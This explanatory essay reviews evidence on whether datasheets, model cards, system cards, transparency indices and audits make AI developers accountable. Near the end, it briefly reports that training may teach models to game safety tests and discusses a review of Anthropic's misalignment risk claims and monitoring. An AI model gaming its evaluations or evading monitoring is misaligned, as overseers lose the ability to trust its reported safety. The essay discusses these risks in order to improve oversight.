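# Do datasheets and model cards improve AI accountability in practice?

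## What are datasheets and model cards, and how were they meant to create accountability?

Datasheets and model cards are documents that AI developers write about their own work. A datasheet contains answers to a set list of questions about a dataset, the collection of examples used to train or test a machine-learning model. The answers cover how people made the dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. A model card accompanies the trained model and states its intended uses, test results and limits. Researchers, many of them at Microsoft and Google, proposed the two formats in 2018 and 2019. Large AI companies now also publish system cards when they release a model or product. These are longer reports that focus on safety tests.

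The formats were created because a dataset could circulate for years while its users knew little about where it came from. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, give the example of German Credit, a set of loan records that researchers often use to test whether an algorithm treats men and women alike. They list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used it this way, although Grömping had shown in 2019 that nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the data. Fabris and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the accumulated backlog of poor documentation and of documentation that exists but never reaches the people who need it. German Credit is an example of the second problem, which suggests that documenting a dataset may not be enough.

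### What accountability requires

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of "accountability" to mean openness. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition also applies to a company that builds AI. It gives three tests: whether a particular person or body receives the developer's account, whether they can check it and judge the conduct behind it, and whether somebody can make the developer bear consequences.

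Under this definition, the obligation can be informal or self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, and the consequence can be a ruined reputation as well as a fine. The forum can also leave the consequences to another body, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and parliament acts on it. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions, and some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require it, because otherwise being held to account would be no different from simply providing information. Transparency alone also doesn't meet his definition, because a developer can publish a great deal without any specific forum scrutinising it.

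### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) based its proposal on a practice in the electronics industry. Manufacturers supply every component, from resistors to microprocessors, with a sheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. An engineer choosing a capacitor can look up the temperatures it tolerates and how its capacitance drifts over 1,000 hours. Someone downloading a set of face photographs often had no comparable documentation.

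The analogy with hardware is a little weaker than it looks, because the proposal adopted the datasheet without the liability that had helped make it routine. In their first draft, Gebru and colleagues gave two reasons datasheets had spread in hardware: buyers could not choose parts without them, and a seller who failed to rule out an unsuitable use could be liable for the damage. Hardware makers could also draw on shared technical standards, some 9,000 of them from the International Electrotechnical Commission alone. Datasets had no such standards, and they acknowledged that many failures of AI are harder to see.

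The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets", from 2021, has more than fifty questions in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution, and maintenance. Under motivation, the dataset's creators state who funded the work. Under composition, they describe known errors and say whether anyone could identify individuals from the data. The collection questions cover who gathered the data, what those workers were paid, and whether the people in the dataset consented and could later withdraw. Under uses, the creators name tasks the dataset should not be used for, and under maintenance they give a contact and say whether there is an erratum.

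Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to make creators reflect on their choices and to inform "dataset consumers", the people who decide whether to build on a dataset. To encourage reflection, they asked creators to read most of the questions before collecting any data, and they opposed automating the answers because that would defeat the purpose. Only the second aim involves a forum in Bovens's sense, because reflection happens in private, though it may well improve a dataset. A consumer who reads a datasheet receives an account and can respond by choosing another dataset, which is a mild consequence. Gebru and colleagues add that policy makers, investigative journalists and people affected by the resulting models might also find datasheets valuable, but they don't say what any of these groups could make a creator do.

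Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of the datasheet questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. One version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, but teams were likely to avoid the questions when they were grouped there. The researchers deleted the section and spread its questions across the other stages, where teams were more willing to answer them. Lawyers then reviewed the draft, and on their advice the researchers replaced explicit questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones from which a reader might infer compliance.

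The change is defensible, because engineers are poorly placed to make legal judgements and a factual answer about consent is more useful than a blank. But it shifted work to the reader. Creators can report how they notified people and whether those people agreed, and leave someone else to decide whether that was lawful. Nobody will consider that question if no one with legal knowledge reads the datasheet.

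### Model cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) extended the idea from data to models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were responding to a series of commercial systems whose biases were discovered only after release, when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition failed to detect her face, and she and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Model cards were meant to help people find such biases before anyone deployed the model.

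The proposed card runs to one or two pages and has nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups and conditions across which performance might vary)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues expected more disclosure in some sections than in others. They wanted developers to test on publicly available data, so that third parties could use it too. They accepted that a company might be unable to share much about its training data, but asked at minimum for basic details such as how the data divides among groups. They also didn't expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. These concessions presumably made the format easier for companies to adopt, but they also let the developer decide how much outsiders would learn about what went into the model.

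Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for AI practitioners, software developers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and policymakers. They also included "impacted individuals", who might use a card to understand a model that had affected them or "to pursue remedies". This last use comes closer to full accountability than anything else in the two founding papers, because an injured person would be using the developer's own account against the developer. Mitchell and colleagues did not describe how that would work or name a body that would hear the complaint.

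### Disaggregated evaluation

The most distinctive part of a model card is disaggregated evaluation: test results reported separately for different groups or conditions instead of as one average. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated it with a model that detects smiles, which they tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs with labels for apparent age and gender. They reported four error rates for each group. One was the false discovery rate, the share of the model's positive predictions that are wrong:

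false discovery rate = false positives / (false positives + true positives)

When the model classified someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. It also had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, meaning that it missed more of their real smiles. The researchers advised that the model might be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that further training on pictures of older men might help. They also disclosed in the card that they had no results by race or skin type, because the dataset lacked those labels.

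An invented example shows how an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose a model predicts 900 smiles in one group and gets 45 wrong, and predicts 100 in another and gets 14 wrong. The false discovery rates are 45/900 = 5% and 14/100 = 14%. The pooled rate is 59/1,000 = 5.9%, close to the first group's rate because that group supplies 90% of the predictions. If the smaller group's rate doubled to 28%, the pooled rate would rise only to 7.3%. Error rates are also harder to measure precisely in small groups, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted confidence intervals where possible. With only 100 predictions, a measured rate of 14% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 21%.

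Breaking results down by one characteristic at a time can also mislead. Mitchell and colleagues recall a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which judges reasoned that the company hired women and Black people, and so could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired were white secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want model cards to include "intersectional" results, for combinations such as age and gender.

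Their other worked example is a card for a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. The card compares two versions of the same model. The earlier version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. This is good evidence that the method can detect a bias and track its repair. It is weaker evidence that a card would have caused the repair, since users had noticed the fault and the developers had worked on it before Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card.

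### Rival formats

Other groups working on the same problem promised different benefits. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed that language datasets include a description of the people whose speech or writing they contain. Bender and Friedman expected this to reduce bias, make scientific claims more precise and spare companies public embarrassment. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) was written mainly for data specialists who need to choose a dataset quickly, in the hope that better choices would lead to better models. IBM's *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) aimed to build consumer trust. It covered whole AI services and was modelled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches, usually based on its own tests, that a product meets a standard. Google's *Data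 Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) was meant to help people with differing expertise make decisions about a dataset from a shared understanding of it. It deliberately excluded ordinary users of the final product, because Pushkarna and colleagues thought they needed a different kind of explanation.

These aims imply different forums. For IBM, the forum was the customer. Arnold and colleagues expected suppliers to publish voluntarily in order to compete, much as appliance makers display energy ratings. They thought third-party certification, if it came at all, would probably be limited to the highest-stakes and most regulated uses. For Bender and Friedman, the forum was the legal process. In the United States, a person whom the government deprives of liberty or property has a right to understand and challenge the decision. They argued that when an automated system contributed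 to the decision, the person cannot properly challenge it without knowing about the data behind the system. The data statement would supply evidence, and the legal process would supply the judgement and the consequences.

Bender and Friedman also imagined a case in which a hospital in Abuja adopts an American hospital's system for spotting disease outbreaks from tweets. The system fails there because one component learned English from edited American and British text and discards most Nigerian tweets as not English. With a data statement for that component, the Abuja staff could have seen the mismatch beforehand and asked for a replacement. This would require staff with the time and skill to check every component, and a supplier willing to respond.

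### The limits that the authors stated

None of these researchers thought that a document could create accountability alone. Bender and Friedman called data statements enabling infrastructure and compared them to accessible technology in a workplace. Even with that technology, disabled people still depend on employers to hire them. Bender and Friedman also worried about making data statements mandatory. In another of their scenarios, a conference requires them, and some researchers stop building new datasets because they can reuse an old one and copy its statement.

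Gebru and colleagues wrote that datasheets "do not provide a complete solution" to bias or harm. Creators cannot foresee every use of a dataset, and they often lack the demographic labels that would expose a bias. Writing datasheets also takes time, and organisations would have to find incentives for doing it. In an earlier draft, Gebru and colleagues also warned that a datasheet might expose the organisation that created the dataset to legal risks, including the accidental release of proprietary information, but they omitted this warning from the final version. In that version, they ask dataset creators to answer questions and link to some supporting documents, such as those from an ethical review, but they do not assign anyone to check the answers.

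The FactSheets and model card proposals differed on verification. Arnold and colleagues, who proposed FactSheets, recognised that a supplier free to choose its own tests might choose flattering ones. They suggested standardising the metrics and test conditions so precisely that customers could reproduce the results, which might avoid what they called the "onerous requirement of third-party testing". Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could standardise model cards tightly enough, at least in the near term, to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental. They wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", so they wanted other tools alongside it, including third-party audits, adversarial testing by people with and without technical training, and better ways for users to report problems.

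## What do published cards and datasheets contain, and do they change what people do?

Most of the evidence about published documentation comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Any model on the site can have a card, and the site supplies a template, so researchers can collect thousands of cards. This evidence covers few of the models that companies sell access to but don't release for download.

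### What model cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had cards, but they drew 90.5% of all downloads. (The preprint's text also gives 44.2% for the share with cards, which does not match the counts.) The table shows how many of the cards had each section.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
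|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model and left out the information that might lead someone to reject it. Even among the 100 most-downloaded models, 61% of cards had no section on limitations. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with evaluation and limitations sections were falling.

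Liang and colleagues detected these sections by searching for keywords, such as CO2 for environmental sections, so a stock phrase counted as much as a careful page. Model-building software had automatically inserted the text of about 85% of the environmental sections. The minority of cards with an evaluation section tended to report averages over a whole test set, so the disaggregated results that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for seem to be uncommon even in those cards.

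Reading cards by hand gives a better idea of their quality. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) checked 132 model documents against 22 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 102 were model cards from Hugging Face, companies and GitHub, a site for sharing software. The other 30 were ordinary GitHub descriptions that did not mention model cards. For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had an answer. Only 35% discussed ethics or bias, and fewer than 10% explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or backed the discussion with measurements.

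On average, the cards on Hugging Face contained about as much information as the GitHub descriptions that did not use the format. Cards from companies, and from GitHub developers who had chosen to use the format, contained more. Hugging Face puts the heading "Model Card" on whatever a developer writes and did not check the content, so the label alone appears to have made little difference. Developers who chose the format may have written more because they already cared about documentation.

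Bhat and colleagues also gave credit for any answer, however thin. One company's card stated that the developers had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, and did not discuss bias further. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that detects people, bags and faces in images, was much more useful because it warned that the model might fail on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, on objects more than 20% hidden, and in dark conditions. Someone planning a night-time camera system could act on the warning about darkness.

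### More recent counts

Cards have become more common since 2022. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found cards for 67% of them. The median card had 238 words, and the shortest had 11 characters. They also traced families of models that developers had adapted from existing ones by fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. In later generations, cards were shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. This matters because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and the original developer's card cannot describe changes that someone else made later.

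In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found a card for 99.6% of them and safety-specific content for 75.2%. They too searched for keywords, taken from a list of risks published by the US standards agency NIST. Many of the safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone had tested the model or when it had failed. Developers also rarely disclosed whether they had trained a model on another model's outputs, so users could not tell where its safety behaviour came from.

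*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) measured how much information a program could extract about the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. An automated tool produced a "bill of materials" for each model, a machine-readable record of what the model consists of and where it came from. The tool found information about datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholder text.

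The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the models. This cannot accurately describe the cards, since Bhat and colleagues found intended uses in more than half of the documents they read. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Their low figures therefore partly reflect how hard it is to process free-form cards automatically, which would still be a problem for a regulator or large buyer who wanted to check thousands of models.

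| Study | Date of data | Models covered | Share with a card | How the researchers assessed content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | All 74,970 on the site | 42.8% | Keywords for each section |
| Laufer and colleagues | 2025 | 1.86 million | 67.0% | Length and similarity of text |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | 99.6% | Safety keywords |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 with over 100 downloads | Not reported | Fields that a tool could fill |

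Only the figures from Liang and colleagues and from Laufer and colleagues come close to showing a trend, because both cover the whole site. The 99.6% describes a tiny group of popular models, which probably had high coverage in 2022 as well. In 2022, 17.4% of cards had a limitations section, and in 2026, 17% of models had recorded limitations. Because one is a share of cards and the other a share of models, and the methods differ, the similar percentages don't show that nothing has changed.

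IBM's researchers had hoped that suppliers would publish better documentation to compete for customers. The evidence for this is mixed. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 66,909 models, the most-downloaded tenth had a median card length of 451 words, against 234 for the bottom 80%. Among the top 500, however, Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its safety documentation. The identity of the developer mattered more. Cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, used far fewer of the safety keywords than cards from Meta and Google, yet Qwen models made up 19% of the 500.

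### What dataset cards contain

Datasets had even less documentation than models. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that 1,925 of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022, or 28.5%, had a card with any content. In a random sample of 321 of these cards, most described the dataset and its structure, but only 17% of the sections on how the dataset was made and 9% of the sections on what to consider before using it had any content.

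The cards often left out information about people. Of the sampled cards, 12% identified the annotators, the workers who label data to train models, and 18% identified who had produced the source material. If the sample is representative, about one in thirty datasets on the whole site had a card that identified its annotators. Hugging Face's template included headings for this information, but most creators left those sections blank.

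Someone else can supply some of this missing documentation later. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent wrote a retrospective datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers had used to train language models. According to Lang Oreamuno and colleagues, Bandy and Vincent found copyright problems, duplicated material and biases that nobody had flagged. This is good evidence that answering a datasheet's questions diligently can expose faults. But outside researchers did this work, after developers had already built models on the data.

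Licence information is also often missing, which can have legal consequences because the licence determines what others may do with a dataset or model. Only 41% of the sampled dataset cards covered licensing. Erfan and colleagues found a licence on record for a higher share of the models they examined, 73%, but the recorded licence may be wrong. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to become more permissive as developers adapted one another's models, sometimes in ways that departed from the original terms. A company that relied on such a card could unknowingly break the original developer's conditions.

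### Effects on the people who read and write documentation

Incomplete documents could still be useful if they changed what people do. Boyd tested this with 23 machine-learning engineers in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). The engineers had to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave them 171 photographs, selected so that about 89% showed white people and 71% showed men. Eleven engineers, assigned at random, also received a datasheet for the photographs. All 23 thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked.

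Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time, so the difference alone is weak evidence. The recordings strengthen the case, because four engineers first raised a problem while reading the datasheet. Another joked through much of the document that its contents were not their concern, but became uneasy and began to think beyond the immediate task after reading that nobody had analysed how using the photographs might affect the people in them.

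There were also signs that a datasheet may be unnecessary and may have drawbacks. All 12 engineers without a datasheet had named at least one problem by the end of an interview that included a direct question about ethics, so a colleague who asks such a question might do as much good. One engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had probably already raised some of the concerns, but still read it critically. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, when race and policing were unusually prominent in the news during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

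It is less clear whether datasheets helped the engineers decide what to do. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) cites the study as showing that engineers struggled to form a plan with or without a datasheet, but Boyd thought they had made too few unprompted decisions for a comparison. Four engineers, all with a datasheet, suggested replacing the photographs altogether. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

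Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool for data scientists who write model cards. It displays the card's sections beside their code, explains what belongs in each and reminds them about empty ones. They asked sixteen data scientists to improve a poor model card and gave half of them the tool. Three of the eight with the tool added something about ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input. None of the other eight did, although the researchers had told everyone about the model card proposal beforehand.

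The tool did not make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three inconsistencies between the card and the code. The eight people with the tool corrected nine of a possible 24, and the eight without it corrected ten. The participants had only about 20 minutes for each task, and those with the tool were still learning it. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who hopes to use cards to hold developers to account, because prompts can lead people to write about a neglected subject without checking whether the rest of the card is true.

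At work, people also have reasons to neglect documentation. Winecoff and Bogen describe research by Heger and colleagues (2022), who studied practitioners in their normal working environment. They saw the benefits of documentation but thought it counted for less in evaluations and promotions than building products. Some left questions blank or reused text about a different system. They were often more interested in complying with company policy than in ethical questions for their own sake, which could leave them unprepared for problems that no policy covered. Good documentation often benefits people in another team or company, so those who write it get little benefit from their work.

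Reflection doesn't help much if the people doing it lack authority. Winecoff and Bogen cite an ethnographic study by Miceli and colleagues (2021) of an organisation that labelled data. Its workers recognised that racial identity is complicated, but the organisation still sorted people into fixed, mutually exclusive racial categories, and business demands largely determined what it documented. In a more encouraging case, Shen and colleagues (2022) worked with Wikipedia communities and treated documentation as a shared exercise in weighing different people's values. Participants discussed the choices together instead of just filling in a form, and the researchers found that the exercise led to better-informed decisions about designing and using AI.

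Winecoff and Bogen, both at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 empirical studies. Only eight of the 37 proposals came with empirical evidence about their use. Most of the others had just a completed example to show that the framework could be filled in. Winecoff and Bogen found plausible ways for documentation to improve AI governance, including better communication between teams and more careful development, but limited evidence directly linking it to better outcomes. They also found that many practitioners skim a document and then talk to the people who wrote it, which can work well inside a company but is much harder for someone who has downloaded a stranger's model.

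### Effects on which models people use

Liang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether cards affect users. They chose 42 fairly popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words, and a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes apiece. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models without new cards as controls. Their method subtracts any general rise or fall in downloads:

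estimated effect = change for models with new cards − change for control models

Liang and colleagues added the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, while those of the controls rose by 2.4%, so the estimated effect was −0.2 percentage points. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within the three weeks after each batch. With so few models, the safest conclusion is that a good card may sometimes attract users.

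Even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that cards make developers accountable. The download count includes automated retrievals by software, as Wu and colleagues point out, so it does not show that anyone read the card. It also does not show whether readers understood the limitations or chose a suitable model. Downloads might rightly fall if a card disclosed a model's limitations, and might rise if it exaggerated the model's strengths. More downloads reward developers for publishing a card, whatever its quality. To show that customers were holding developers to account, researchers would need evidence that people had abandoned models because of what they read, or had pressed the developers to fix them.

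Users could apply that pressure on Hugging Face, where models have public discussion pages. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) classified 662 discussions about 38 popular models, placing some under more than one topic. Of these, 137 were about access and licensing, 121 about getting a model to run, 72 about documentation and example code, and 4 about bias or content moderation. The pages mainly attract people who are trying to use a model, and someone harmed by a model may not know which one was responsible.

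## Can outsiders rely on what developers write about their own models?

A developer can fill in every section of a model card and still mislead readers, because it controls both the testing and the reporting. It chooses the tests and may prefer those on which its model does well. It also runs them, and small decisions, such as how many attempts the model gets at each question, can change the score. It then decides which results to publish and how to describe them. In most cases, no outsider repeats the tests or looks at the unpublished results.

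In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", a practice with a mixed record in other industries. They write that published information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test, and that readers can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

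Independent evidence supports at least part of their complaint. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 large developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability being tested, and readers can't correct for this if they don't know the extent of the overlap.

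Safety tests have a similar weakness. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report how their models do on tests of whether they behave as intended, but training may have taught the models to game those tests. The developer may not know whether this has happened. Self-reported results can therefore be misleading even if the developer is honest, and a developer who believes a model is safe will probably find it easier to dismiss a bad result as the product of a faulty test than to dismiss a good result that way.

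### Claims that an auditor can test

Defenders of documentation reply that a published claim gives outsiders something to check. If a card reports a false discovery rate of 5% on a public dataset, anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, and a wrong figure would embarrass the developer.

Deborah Raji co-authored the model card paper and became a leading advocate of audits, which suggests that documentation and auditing are compatible. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues including Mitchell and Gebru, described how a company could audit its own system before release. Its auditors would collect documents, including datasheets and model cards, and then run their own tests. Internal auditors can see unreleased models and private records, but they share an employer with the people whose work they examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu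 and colleagues, examined audits by outsiders. It compared audit systems in finance, health and environmental regulation, and concluded that audits were unlikely to produce accountability without well-designed institutions around them.

The defenders' reply works only if the claims are precise. Nvidia's warning about objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels is easy to test, but a general warning about harmful content is almost impossible to disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra would therefore put less effort into verifying those claims and more into producing and publishing evidence, so that outside scientists could form their own views and judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

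This is partly an argument for better documentation. It also applies much more to loss of control, where researchers have no settled methods, than to the error rates Mitchell and colleagues had in mind.

### Scoring developers on 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known attempt to compare how much large developers disclose. Its creators, mostly at Stanford University, launched it in October 2023. They use 100 yes-or-no indicators and give a company one point for each disclosure they consider satisfactory. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. One indicator in the early editions was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labour (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*).

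| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers found | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers' own searches for 6 | 40 | 95 |

The 2024 edition provides some of the better evidence that outsiders can get facts out of companies by asking. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models. Less impressively, some gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. Still, the researchers acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, because they asked questions, received answers and published a judgement,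 although the only consequence they could impose was damage to a company's reputation.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Wan and colleagues changed many of the indicators, adding more about how companies acquire data and how people use the models. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and had to search for information themselves where a company did not submit a report.

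But some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The newly included companies also don't account for the drops of 29 points in Meta's score and 37 in Mistral's, although the new indicators might account for part of them.

Scores in 2025 ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues concluded from this spread that openness depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it, not on industry-wide pressures. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

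### Does the index reward the right thing?

A few days after the first edition of the index appeared, the research group EleutherAI published a long critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index mostly measured how well a company had documented a commercial product. They compared this to calling a gun maker more transparent because it hands out leaflets about firearm injuries. They also argued that a company could hire staff to write something about every indicator without changing how it behaved or telling anyone much of value, while smaller research groups could not afford to do the same.

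Lambert and colleagues' most telling example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 48% on the index although, in their view, OpenAI had disclosed nothing significant about how it made the model. They calculated that releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and its training data earned only 3 of the 100 points, even though these releases let outsiders check a developer's claims. They were not neutral, since they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, and they thought the index had scored that openly released model unfairly. But several of their complaints are easy to check, such as that BLOOM-Z lost points for information its developers had published in a research paper.

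The index's creators had already conceded much of the general objection in their 2023 paper, acknowledging that transparency is not the same as responsibility and that companies can game it. They argued that transparency could still help if outside experts, independent auditors and affected communities used the information. They also told Lambert and colleagues that a developer could earn points on six indicators by releasing a model's weights. Lambert and colleagues replied that OpenAI had earned five of those six for GPT-4 without releasing its weights.

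Neither answer addresses whether the disclosures are true. An index like this can show that IBM disclosed far more than xAI, but a disclosure that scores well can still be false, and a company that is open about its model can still sell a dangerous one. The 2025 results also lend some support to the complaint about paperwork, because companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. That may be fair if the purpose is to encourage disclosure, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a safety rating when choosing a product.

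### Late and missing system cards

The index measures disclosure once a year, but outsiders most need a system card on the day a model becomes available. Three large developers missed that date in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model's safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April and said it would not publish a separate system card because the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, but its model card is dated 20 August. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results.

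The explanations from Google and OpenAI have some merit, since a company may reasonably write less about a preview or a model that adds little to what it already sells. Both companies promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, but each decided for itself which models qualified, with no outside body involved. The promise was also voluntary, unlike the California law that a watchdog group later accused OpenAI of breaking.

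These disputes also offer some support to defenders of documentation. Critics, including researchers at rival companies, noticed the missing cards because publishing one at release had become normal. That expectation puts some pressure on developers, though it can't guarantee that the eventual card is accurate.

By 2026, at least some system cards included work by outsiders. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 included METR's summary of its own assessment of how well the model could do AI research (METR, 2026). METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but it could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

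### What an audit would add

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much more access. They define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously checking a developer's safety and security claims using non-public information. Auditors would choose their own measures and examine the whole company, including its decision-making and any models it uses only internally. Audit findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. That would correct a weakness of system cards, since a company can alter a model or the software around it soon after publishing the card.

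Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for advanced AI in general, although auditors at the lower levels still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They want the leading companies to reach the second level soon, where auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

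More access won't help much if the auditor is incompetent or too friendly with the developer. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and related work. It found that people used the word "audit" for very different activities, so a company's claim that its product had been audited was hard to verify. It recommended compulsory independent audits against defined standards, publication of the main findings, and some formal evaluation of auditors.

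Brundage and colleagues make similar proposals. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how far outside checking had developed by late 2026. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it argues how much danger its models pose. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Misalignment means models acting on aims that their developers did not intend. The reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively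 lightweight.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

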